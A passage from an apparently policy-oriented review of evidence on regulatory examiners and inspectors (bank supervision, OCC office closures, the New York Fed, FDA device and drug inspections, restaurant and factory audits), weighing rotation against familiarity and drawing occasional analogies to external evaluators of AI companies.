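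An examiner's strictness can also depend on which agency employs them. Federal and state agencies take turns examining some banks, and the federal examiners tend to give the same bank a worse rating. Correia and colleagues used these schedules to compare similar banks that happened to get a stricter or more lenient agency early in the 2008 financial crisis. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, partly because strict supervisors closed troubled banks that lenient ones allowed to continue. The overall failure rate was 3.4 percent. The banks that failed under strict supervision cost the deposit insurance fund less, but strictness also reduced lending.

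AI evaluators may carry a similar habit of suspicion or trust from one company to another. An experienced team might raise more objections than a novice team in its first review of a new company, without being more accurate. Counting objections, such as those in METR's reviews of Anthropic, would not show whether the experienced team was more accurate. It would be more useful to know how many turned out to be correct.

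### Closed field offices

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) studies what happens when banks lose their local supervisors. The OCC supervises nationally chartered banks through more than 60 field offices, and the paper uses the agency's old internal telephone directories to trace three decades of openings and closings. The OCC tended to close a small office and merge it with a larger one nearby when the larger one was losing business. The closures therefore had little to do with the condition of the banks that the small offices supervised, which makes them a fairly good natural experiment.

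After the OCC closed an office, the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7 percent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area. A ratio of 9 percent, for example, would fall to about 8.7 percent. The ratio fell because the banks paid more to shareholders, not because they suffered unusual losses. Their dividends rose by 10 percent more than those of unaffected banks. The fall in capital appeared about a year after the closure and lasted for more than four years, and bank failures rose after two to three years. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks built up capital. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no effect.

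The researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), adds that the effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisors. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, covers closures by all three federal agencies from 2002 to 2013 and finds a similar pattern at small local banks. Affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, mostly in riskier kinds of loan, and set aside less money for losses. They were also more likely to fail in the 2008–09 crisis. In both studies, the harm from putting distance between supervisors and banks outweighed any gain, such as a lower risk of capture.

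Local contact evidently has some value, but that value doesn't necessarily come from years of getting to know one bank. A supervisor can also learn a lot from frequent visits, which are harder to make from a distance. Distance may also reduce the hours available for each bank, since an examiner who spends more of the week driving has less time to read loan files. Gopalan and colleagues compared banks under the same office to hold its resources constant, but acknowledged that the office might divide those resources differently.

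One of their results even counts against the importance of long acquaintance. Banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted *less* to losing it. If a supervisor's accumulated knowledge of a bank had kept it cautious, those banks should have reacted most. Perhaps the old office could hand over better records on them, or they were steadier banks to begin with. Supervisors may also have gone easier on banks they had known for a long time, so the closure removed less scrutiny. The result comes from an early presentation of the study and doesn't show which explanation is right. It is still the only evidence in these studies on years of contact with a bank, which the Federal Reserve data don't cover.

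### When the supervisors left Little Rock

The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, lost most of its supervision staff much more suddenly when it moved to Dallas in 1983. It supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly financed home mortgages, in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Politicians and businesses in Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s. It went ahead within months of its approval, and the relocation packages were meagre. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including its chief.

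Nearly all of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 lenders between them, across 550,000 square miles. Before the move, the bank's president had warned that supervision took skills that were "not routinely available in any job market".

A separate group of examiners did not resign in such numbers. But they mostly checked the books for compliance with the rules, while the supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers and pressed lenders to change. The disruption also reduced the number of examinations by 28 percent, and many of the rest were short visits.

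Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered lenders in the district with those elsewhere, which followed the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. Risky property investments, as a share of assets, rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district on average, and over 7 points more by the end of 1985. The district's lenders also grew 15 to 21 percent faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger.

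A regional boom does not seem to explain this. Similar commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and showed no such change. The pattern also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared only Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states that produced little oil. They estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

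This is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, but much weaker evidence about local knowledge, because the district lost its experts and its manpower at the same time. The two remaining supervisors could not have watched 500 lenders even if they had known every lender's managers personally. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) says trainees would have needed years to match the senior staff who left. That is plausible, but the study did not compare new supervisors with experienced ones who had the same number of lenders to supervise.

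The rescue is better evidence on whether examiners' skill transfers to unfamiliar firms. Early in 1986 the other eleven districts committed 250 supervisors and examiners to an intensive six-week effort. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, these outsiders had no informal knowledge of the local lenders, yet the extra risk-taking stopped growing when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent above the previous year's level, and the findings led to more than 500 criminal referrals. The examiners' general skill was evidently enough to do a lot of good.

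But the outsiders had an easier task than an AI evaluator at a new company. After two years of neglect, some of the problems must have been obvious, and the outsiders came in large numbers with legal powers. They also knew the rules and the standard financial reports from their own districts, and AI has no equivalent of either. Kandrac and Schlusche think the outsiders might have achieved even more with local knowledge. They also suggest that risk-taking later declined partly because the district's new permanent supervisors were gaining that knowledge, but they did not test either idea.

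An AI institute that lost most of its testers would also struggle to find 250 replacements, because only a few governments have experienced AI evaluators to lend. The Little Rock district could borrow examiners from eleven other districts that did the same work.

### Less time at banks in 2026

American regulators are reducing some of their contact with banks. In September 2026, OCC head Jonathan Gould announced limits on how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The same month, federal regulators estimated that up to 188 more community banks might qualify for an 18-month examination cycle (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). The Federal Reserve is also reorganizing its supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul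 of its bank supervision*).

These changes could eventually provide better evidence than the older studies. A limit on days reduces the time examiners spend at a bank without moving their office or dismissing anyone, so researchers might be able to separate the value of being on site from the value of having an office nearby or more examiners. They would need the OCC to release confidential ratings, and they would have to account for its effort to narrow what examiners look at during the same period.

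Another new policy may make some on-site work more important. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July the agencies said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it at the bank instead. This protects banks from leaks, but it could make it harder for an agency to retain what its examiners learn. If an examiner reads a document at the bank and cannot take a copy, a successor will have only the examiner's notes or will have to ask to see the document again.

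## Resident examiners at the New York Fed and the rules on rotation

A resident examiner works full-time at one large bank, often from an office on its premises, and may deal with the same managers for years. If long contact with one firm teaches examiners things they could not learn on visits, or makes them lenient, the effect should be strongest among residents. The best-known criticism of resident examiners concerns the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks that carry out the Federal Reserve's supervision. Several of the country's largest banks are in its district.

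### The Beim report

In the spring of 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. That meant investigating the results of closer contact between examiners and banks, which Beim, a former banker, had recommended when he first advised the New York Fed in 1997. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he had recommended that examiners spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and monitor them continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year.

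Eight senior employees helped Beim, and the team interviewed New York Fed staff, including people who supervised the big banks. The team expected the report to stay internal, so they had little reason to soften it.

Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and did not follow up forcefully on those they found. One person told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

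The report was just as critical of how the New York Fed treated its staff. Employees were afraid to contradict their superiors, and some waited to hear what their boss thought before giving an opinion. Findings needed so many rounds of agreement that they often ended up weaker than the examiners had intended.

Most of Beim's advice concerned this second problem. He wanted the New York Fed to hire independent thinkers, even if some were disruptive, and to assess employees partly on their willingness to speak up. Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that he had recommended giving officers more incentives for "disagreement and contrarian thinking". He also said that Dudley had seemed very pleased with the report. The public saw it only because the commission that investigated the financial crisis subpoenaed it and posted it online.

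The interviews are candid, but they are weak evidence about residents in particular. The team interviewed people who had just lived through a disaster and had reason to blame their bosses or the banks, and it did not compare residents with examiners who only visited. Three weeks is also too short to form the loyalties that people usually worry about in long postings. The newcomer was more likely watching colleagues who already deferred to the bank, or learning from them how to do the job.

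### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

After the crisis, the New York Fed recruited specialists to work inside the largest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, who joined in October 2011 and was assigned to the team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked the firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that Federal Reserve guidance called for. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

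The New York Fed denied that the two events were connected. It said it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance, and it rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision. The head of the Goldman team had disputed the finding, pointing to a section on conflicts of interest in Goldman's code of conduct. Segarra did not think this section amounted to the kind of policy the guidance required.

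She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 the news organization ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one, the head of the team calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The recordings suggest that his team nevertheless questioned Goldman about it only gently. Two months later Dudley and Beim appeared before the Senate subcommittee (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*).

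Segarra had sued in October 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. The law covers employees who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, holding that the guidance on conflicts of interest was only advisory, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. The courts therefore did not decide whether Segarra was right about Goldman or why she lost her job.

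The dispute is hard to judge from outside because both sides could claim expertise. Segarra knew what compliance policies looked like at other banks, and her managers could say they understood Goldman and the New York Fed's procedures better than someone who had just arrived. An experienced examiner who overrules a newcomer may be correcting a naive mistake, or may have become used to something that should be alarming.

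### Closeness, hierarchy and jobs

Critics of the New York Fed often use "capture" for three different problems. An examiner may go easy on a bank because of a good relationship with its staff, because a superior at the agency discourages criticism, or because the examiner hopes to work in the industry. These problems have different remedies. Rotation moves an examiner to a different firm after a fixed time or number of visits, and it mainly addresses the first problem.

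The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed all three federal bank regulators for the risk of capture. *Large Bank Supervision*, its 2017 report on the Federal Reserve, cites research suggesting that regulators come to value relationships built through repeated contact and may avoid decisions that would harm them. Banks can encourage this by making confrontation unpleasant and cooperation "socially or intellectually rewarding", according to *Bank Supervision*, GAO's 2020 report on the FDIC. The intellectual reward may be especially strong for AI evaluators, many of whom would enjoy discussing an unreleased model with the people who built it.

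Superiors can pressure examiners without any of this. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the openness of the New York Fed's teams depended on who led them. Some managers let staff speak freely, while others were highly prescriptive, asked for little documentation and forbade examiners to deal with a bank unless the manager was present. None of the four Reserve Banks that supervised the largest firms had a formal way for an examiner to report a dissenting view. The Federal Reserve introduced one in August 2017, but in GAO's focus groups that year, two employees said the problems the inspector general had described continued in their teams.

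Long acquaintance with a bank's managers cannot explain why supervisors were slow to act before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The examiners did not know the bank particularly well, because it had grown quickly and a largely new team had taken over its supervision in 2021. The Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, still found that supervisors had been too deliberative and had kept gathering evidence in a culture that prized consensus. Beim had made a similar complaint about the New York Fed, a different Reserve Bank, fourteen years earlier.

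Banking agencies deal with the third problem, the "revolving door" between regulators and industry, by restricting later employment. For one year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take paid work from a bank that he or she had primary responsibility for examining in the last year at the Reserve Bank. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended this ban from the heads of the teams at large banks to their deputies and several other positions, which more than doubled the number of people covered (Federal Reserve, 2016). The penalties include a fine of up to $250,000 and exclusion from the industry for up to five years. If an examiner of any rank joins a bank that he or she examined in the previous 12 months, the Reserve Bank must also check the examiner's working papers for signs of leniency, according to the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General.

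A one-year ban doesn't stop an examiner from hoping for a job at a different bank, and research on whether such hopes cause leniency is mixed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced careers through a large collection of published CVs and found that more people moved from regulators to the private sector in periods of tough enforcement. One would expect the opposite if regulators earned jobs by going easy on banks. The researchers thought the finding fitted better with banks hiring former regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules.

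That explanation reflects better on examiners, but if it is right, they have a reason to prefer rules that only insiders understand. A study of patent examiners, which GAO cites, is less reassuring. It found that they granted lower-quality patents to clients of law firms in the regions where they later went to work.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have not kept the records needed to check whether bank examiners were lenient towards their future employers. GAO found in 2017 that the Federal Reserve did not systematically maintain data on where departing employees went, and in 2020 that the FDIC had no process for collecting this information.

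Ethics rules are better at catching financial conflicts than at catching examiners who have gradually adopted a bank's view of its own risks. A Federal Reserve examiner may not accept even a $15 sweatshirt from a bank he or she examines. Between 2011 and 2015, the New York Fed recorded 42 violations of its ethics rules by staff who supervised the largest firms. An automated check of brokerage accounts caught 34 of them, but no such check can detect a gradual change in an examiner's views.

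Personal ties can also add to the risks of the revolving door. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* mentions a case in which a former Goldman employee admitted illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed. Moving that friend to another bank's team might have removed his access to particular documents but would not have ended the friendship.

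### The rotation rules

Rotation could make examiners more independent by limiting how long they can build relationships with one bank's managers and by bringing in successors who may discover what their predecessors missed or ignored. All three federal agencies use rotation, but they do not apply it to everyone who influences a bank's supervision.

| Agency | Position | Longest time at one bank |
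|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Main contact for a large bank, who leads the supervisory team | Generally five years |
| OCC | Examiner in charge of a large bank | Five years |
| FDIC | Examiner in charge of a large bank | Five years |
| FDIC | Examiner in charge of a small bank | Two examinations in a row |
| FDIC | Case manager for a large bank | No limit |

GAO has found several times that the rules leave gaps. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) criticized the OCC for judging its risk of capture only by the tone of its media coverage and how much its examiners rotated. An agency using only these measures could conclude that it was safe even if its managers routinely weakened findings or its examiners hoped for jobs at banks.

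The OCC also did not require teams at large banks to record the discussions that led to important decisions, and it told them to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC said that keeping early drafts "serves little purpose", according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*. But a draft may be the only evidence that an examiner raised a problem and a superior removed it from the document.

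The OCC at first agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations, but eventually carried out seven to GAO's satisfaction. By October 2022, examiners had to explain in writing why a proposed criticism was left out of the final letter to the bank.

The longest dispute concerns the FDIC's case managers. They are the main contacts for their assigned banks, review examination reports and help decide how to correct a bank's problems. They work in regional offices and visit the banks only occasionally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended that the FDIC consider rotating case managers responsible for large banks, which for the FDIC are those with at least $10 billion in assets. GAO had interviewed 109 examiners across the three agencies, and examiners at two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate.

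Examiners also told GAO that FDIC managers had changed their findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge did not learn that findings were missing until the final report went to the bank. This looks more like Beim's second problem than his first, and rotating the on-site examiners would not have helped.

The FDIC rejected the recommendation on rotation, arguing that case managers are a safeguard because they provide a second opinion on examiners who spend more time at the bank. It also doubted that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had a comparable role, and complained that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. GAO responded by limiting its recommendation to case managers for large banks, since most FDIC-supervised banks are small and a rule for all of them could be onerous.

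In February 2026 the FDIC told GAO about new procedures that require managers to consult examiners before changing important findings. GAO accepted the procedures, but the FDIC did not change its position on rotation. On 8 June GAO wrote to the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, and listed rotation among its priority recommendations. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) says that rotation could reduce threats to independence and help ensure that decisions to escalate a problem rest on evidence.

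GAO's argument is plausible, but GAO has not shown that case managers become more lenient the longer they stay. It relied on general principles of internal control and on a small number of interviews, whose details it withheld from the FDIC to protect the examiners from retaliation. The FDIC offered no evidence that its long-serving case managers are as tough as new ones, though it could compare the two using its own records.

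### What a change of examiner does

Two studies come closer to measuring the effect of changing examiners. The first, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), compared the ratings that federal and state agencies gave the same bank. Like Correia and colleagues' work on bank failures, it used the alternation between federal and state examiners. The agencies took turns on a fixed schedule, so a bank in trouble could not arrange a lenient examiner.

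Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed the downgrades at their next examination. Banks responded to federal examinations by reporting more bad loans and holding more capital. In states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider, banks failed more often. The study attributed the gap to the greater weight that state agencies gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. It found no support for the claim that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

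However, the study compares agencies, not new examiners with long-serving ones. Both agencies keep returning to the same bank, possibly with the same people. If the same federal examiner had made every other visit for a decade, the study would still count each visit as a change.

The second study, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), used internal records from a large American bank's operations in Argentina. Loan officers there monitored the bank's corporate borrowers and rated how likely they were to repay. The bank's policy was to give each borrower a new officer after about three years, so officers could predict roughly when a successor would take over.

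As the time for a successor to take over approached, the officers' ratings contained more bad news and predicted repayment more accurately, and the bank relied on them more when deciding how much to lend. The officers seem to have been protecting their careers, since reporting a borrower's problems themselves hurt them less than having a successor discover them.

This suggests that rotation can improve an evaluator's work before anyone moves. But officers who became more honest as rotation approached had presumably been holding something back earlier.

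Bank examiners may not respond the same way. A bank loses money when a loan goes bad, and it can damage the career of the loan officer who hid the problem. An examiner's superiors may not want the bad news, and they may have approved the earlier lenient rating. A successor who criticized that rating would also be criticizing the boss. In an agency like the one Beim described, examiners could have little reason to fear what a successor would find.

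The loan study also does not show how long an examiner should stay. It compares officers close to a handover with officers who were not, all under the same three-year rule. The same effect might appear at the end of a two-year or seven-year term. To choose a term length, a researcher would need to know how much an examiner learns, and how much independence he or she loses, in each additional year.

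A better test would follow examiners at large banks from their first year to their last and check whether their ratings became less accurate predictors of later trouble. The five-year rules would help because they force examiners to leave regardless of performance. Researchers would have to adjust for each examiner's usual harshness, because a new examiner can change a rating even when the bank and the evidence are the same. Studies of factory inspectors, who visit the same site a known number of times, come closer to this design.

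### The cost of starting again

The obvious drawback of rotation is that it replaces an examiner who knows the bank with one who doesn't. If a new examiner needs a year to understand a large bank, someone still learning holds the job for a fifth of the time under a five-year limit and half the time under a two-year limit. Nobody has measured how long the learning takes, but staff at all four Reserve Banks that GAO visited in its 2017 review stressed the importance of on-the-job training, and some called it the most important part of becoming an effective examiner.

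Much of what an examiner learns in this way would still be useful at the next bank. The main loss is knowledge specific to the firm, such as which committee really makes a decision, which reports the managers trust, and what the bank promised to fix two years ago.

The last of these is important because banks take a long time to correct problems. GAO estimated that banks supervised by the Federal Reserve resolved 72 percent of examiners' concerns within two years, another 15 percent in the third year and about 8 percent in the fourth. An examiner who raised several concerns on arrival and left after two years would therefore hand over more than a quarter of them unresolved, compared with about 5 percent after four years. By this measure, a five-year limit looks reasonable and a two-year limit rather short. However, tired examiners may have closed some concerns by accepting inadequate corrections,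 and a successor might have reopened them.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how a badly timed change of examiners can delay action. Its new team took over in 2021 but did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. The Federal Reserve began work on an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. The bank had moved into a category with stricter rules when the team changed, so this was not an ordinary rotation, and the consensus culture also slowed the team down. But examiners who are still learning about a bank will find it harder to persuade their superiors that it is in danger.

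Agencies can reduce the loss by not moving everyone at once. The Federal Reserve's five-year limit applies to the person who leads a team, so deputies and specialists can stay on and tell the new leader what happened before. But a team that has grown too comfortable with a bank may pass on its attitude along with its knowledge. Replacing only the leader may still do much to correct this, because the inspector general found that leaders largely determine how freely their teams speak.

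Some of the records that GAO wanted as a protection against capture would also help in a handover. If an OCC examiner has to write down why a criticism was dropped, the next examiner can look into it again. FDIC examiners used to track their recommendations to large banks in individual spreadsheets. In 2025 the agency introduced a shared tool for this, so a successor can now see at once which recommendations are still open.

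The New York Fed also spreads knowledge before anyone leaves, by connecting its specialists both to a team at one bank and to "horizontal" teams, which examine the same issue at several banks. Someone who knows one bank's trading risks in detail can then compare notes with colleagues who know the same risks at other banks. This also makes one examiner's odd judgement more likely to be noticed.

Having the old and new examiners work together for a period would pass on more tacit knowledge than any file. But it could undermine the benefit that Hertzberg and colleagues found, because a successor who learns about the bank mainly from the predecessor may also learn which problems to regard as normal. An agency could avoid this by having the newcomer review the records and write down their own doubts before the two start working together.

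Rotation would be harder for AI evaluators to organize than it is for banking agencies. A five-year limit is longer than either the UK or the US institute has existed, and a company may replace its leading model several times a year, so a sensible limit would probably be much shorter. Evaluators also have few companies to rotate between and few people to send. If METR moved its six evaluators at Anthropic to OpenAI after a year or two, it would need qualified successors, and the companies' fears about trade secrets might prevent the move.

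## FDA inspectors who return to the same factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medical devices and drugs. An inspector tours the plant, reads its records and writes up any failure to follow the manufacturing rules. One device maker, for example, used a statistical tool unsuited to spotting trends in its quality problems. The FDA gives each inspection one of three grades. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing that justifies further steps, and "voluntary action indicated" leaves any correction to the plant. "Official action indicated" means the FDA will recommend a sanction, such as a warning letter or the seizure of products.

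These inspectors are easier to study than resident bank examiners. Researchers can count how often each inspector has visited each plant and check the inspection grades against later recalls, which a company may have to make if it finds a fault in a device.

### Recalls after first and later visits

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched 4,767 inspections of 2,244 medical device plants over seven years with 2,863 recalls. They used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at any given time. The model accounted for a plant's recent recalls, the number and riskiness of its products, and the company that owned it, among other things.

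The inspectors' grades predicted recalls. In the simplest model in the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, plants with the best grade had a recall hazard about a third lower than plants with the worst. But the difference shrank each time the same inspector came back. By an inspector's third visit to a plant, a good grade indicated little or no reduction in recall hazard.

Ball and colleagues also found that recalls became more common when the same inspector returned to a plant, whatever grade the inspector gave. Compared with the period after an inspector's first visit, the hazard of a recall was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third.

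To see what this means in practice, suppose that 10 plants in 100 would have at least one recall in some period after a first visit. If the hazard is h times as high, the share of plants with a recall becomes:

share = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^h

The share of plants with a recall would be 12.0 percent after a second visit (h = 1.21) and 15.2 percent after a third (h = 1.57). An inspector who returns to a few plants would never notice a difference that small, but the FDA could find it in its own records.

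### Small numbers and troubled plants

The data include 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. The true increase after a third visit could therefore be well above or below 57 percent, while the 21 percent figure is more reliable.

Ball and colleagues also describe the hazard result as post hoc, meaning they ran that analysis after their main one. Researchers who go back to their data with new questions are more likely to find a pattern that is due to chance. The finding that grades become less reliable deserves more trust because it comes from the main analysis, in which Ball and colleagues tested whether grades predict recalls and how an inspector's experience affects this.

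A more serious objection is that the FDA may send the same inspector back to a troubled plant because that inspector knows what is wrong there. Repeat visits would then be correlated with recalls without causing them. In the raw data, plants with more recalls in the past three years tended to have inspectors who had been there more often, though the correlation was weak (0.17). But when Ball and colleagues controlled for other differences between plants, neither recent recalls nor the previous grade predicted a returning inspector. Assignments were not random, since plants whose devices needed the FDA's strictest form of approval were more likely to see the same inspector again, but the main analysis already controlled for approval type.

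They also analyzed routine and compliance inspections separately, and the hazard rose with repeat visits in both. It still rose after they accounted for lasting differences between inspectors, so the result is not merely due to worse inspectors making more return visits. However, they could not rule out every difference between plants. For instance, a remote plant may keep seeing the same inspector because few others live nearby, and remote plants may be riskier in ways the data do not record.

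A recall can also be a good sign, because an inspector who knows a plant well might prompt one by finding an old fault that a newcomer would have missed. But such an inspector would presumably also give the worst grade more often, and returning inspectors did not. Most of the recalls were for faults of moderate severity, and only 80 of the 2,863 were in the most serious class.

### Complacent inspectors or relaxed plants

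Ball said the findings suggest a risk of inspector complacency, according to the trade publication Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). His co-author Enno Siemsen put more of the blame on the factories. In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, Siemsen said that familiarity may be "enabling the plant to relax its standards".

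A complacent inspector overlooks faults that a newcomer would catch. Even when an inspector is as careful as ever, a plant's managers can learn what that inspector checks and neglect everything else.

Returning inspectors should have given more bad grades if plants had got worse while inspectors stayed alert, and fewer if inspectors had become lax while plants stayed the same. The appendix shows no clear change in either direction. Together with the rise in recalls, this suggests that plants got worse and inspectors also became lax, or that plants relaxed mainly where the inspector was not looking. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in the grades.

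Ball and colleagues then separated consecutive visits by one inspector from visits where another inspector had come in between. Only consecutive visits were associated with more recalls. When an inspector returned after a colleague's visit, the recall hazard was about 40 percent lower. That benefit is implausibly large and rests on 423 visits, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the result suggests that familiarity with a plant is not harmful in itself. Perhaps a colleague's visit stops managers from adapting to one person's habits, or gives the returning inspector a second opinion to consider.

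### Restaurants in Florida

Restaurant inspections offer much more data. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced hygiene inspections of 60,976 restaurants in Florida. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.4 violations, and returning inspectors reported 7.4. After Jin and Lee allowed for differences between restaurants and between inspectors, new inspectors still reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than inspectors on a second visit, depending on the type of violation. Each further visit by the same inspector reduced the number by only 2 percent or less.

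Jin and Lee dealt better with the objection about troubled premises. Restaurants often got a new inspector because the old one had left or the agency had hired someone, not because of the state of the kitchen. When the two researchers used only the changes of inspector that such departures and hirings could explain, new inspectors again reported more violations.

Corruption is an unlikely explanation because restaurants had little reason to bribe or court an inspector. Only 1.6 percent of inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a different branch of the agency set the amount.

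Jin and Lee also tried to separate how much of the gap came from inspectors and how much from restaurants. Some inspectors care most about dirty surfaces and others about how staff store food. If a restaurant cleans to suit its last inspector, a new inspector with different priorities should find what it has neglected. This effect was small for critical violations and absent or reversed for other kinds. Most of the gap remained even when the new inspector was no stricter than the previous one, which Jin and Lee attributed to "fresher eyes". The gap was also wider when the previous inspector had been visiting the restaurant for longer, as one would expect if inspectors become less thorough over time.

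The Florida inspectors therefore seem to have changed more than the restaurants did. However, Jin and Lee (2018), the published version, still lists restaurants tailoring their efforts as one of the two best explanations. A device manufacturer also has far more to gain than a restaurant from studying its inspector, because a sanction could stop it from selling its products.

The restaurant study counts violations without testing whether the extra ones newcomers reported had anything to do with illness, and a newcomer who reports two more trivial faults has not necessarily done a better inspection. The device study avoids this weakness.

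### Auditors in clothing and toy factories

Western brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill obtained one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, locked emergency exits and pay below the minimum wage.

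Factories tend to improve between audits, so a returning auditor would find fewer violations even without growing lax. Short and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each factory with itself and accounting for how many audits it had already had. Audit teams still reported 4 percent fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one member had audited the factory before. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not deliberately send familiar auditors to better factories.

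The effect is much smaller than in Florida. One reason may be that a returning auditor often came with colleagues who had never seen the factory, since well over half of the audits used teams of two or more. If so, a mixed team keeps someone who knows the site and still gets most of the benefit of having new auditors, but the study did not test this.

Short and colleagues had expected returning auditors to report less, partly because of tacit knowledge. People tend to notice what fits their existing knowledge, so an auditor who found blocked exits last year will look at the exits again and may miss a new problem with wages. Friendship with the managers could also lead auditors to report less, and the researchers could not separate the two causes.

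Who paid for the audit affected the number of reported violations more than familiarity did. Teams reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid.

### Experience in general

General auditing experience had the opposite effect from experience at one factory. Short and colleagues found that teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had been with the company for longer, though each additional year added less. Managers told them that auditors pick up techniques, such as how to tell that a factory employs children who are absent on the day of the audit. Auditors can use these techniques at any factory. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses also reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

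The FDA's inspections of drug plants also show benefits from experience. In an early version of *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 inspections by 783 inspectors between 1990 and 2003. They counted how many inspections each inspector had recently done at any plant. An inspector with ten inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to conclude that official action was needed than one with five. An inspector with fifteen was 24 points more likely than one with five, so most of the gain came between five and ten inspections.

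Inspections from the year before that gave no such benefit, and Macher and colleagues suggest that this is because inspectors forget. The result held when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between the most active inspectors, which makes it less likely that busy inspectors were simply better all along. It also held when the researchers did the same for the most frequently inspected plants.

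Training had large effects in both directions. Inspectors who had taken a course on sterilization were about 26 percentage points more likely to call for official action, while courses on two other subjects made inspectors 22 and 33 points less likely to do so. Good training may teach an inspector to dismiss a false alarm as well as to recognize a real fault. Macher and colleagues did not track what happened to the drugs, so they could not say which inspectors were right.

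| Study | What it measured | Experience at the same site | Experience in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, device plants | Later recalls | Grades predict less; recall hazard up 21% after the second visit and 57% after the third | Little or no effect |
| Jin and Lee, restaurants | Violations reported | Newcomers report 13 to 18% more than inspectors on a second visit | Inspectors with 30 or fewer inspections report 18 to 27% more |
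| Short and colleagues, supplier factories | Violations reported | 4% fewer when an auditor returns | More with years of service, at a falling rate |
| Macher and colleagues, drug plants | Calls for official action | Not measured | More with inspections in the past year |

All three studies that measured inspectors' experience at one site found that it makes them report less or makes their grades less reliable. The studies covered different industries and handled the obvious objections in different ways, so the effect is probably real, although its size varies considerably.

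The studies disagree about the effect of general experience. Florida's new inspectors reported more violations than senior ones, but experienced auditors and recently active drug inspectors found more than their less experienced or less recently active colleagues. Short and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain this. New inspectors often don't know which faults are dangerous, so they report everything, whereas experienced ones let minor faults pass. Experienced inspectors would then report fewer violations in a job with many trivial rules and more in a job where the serious faults are hard to find.

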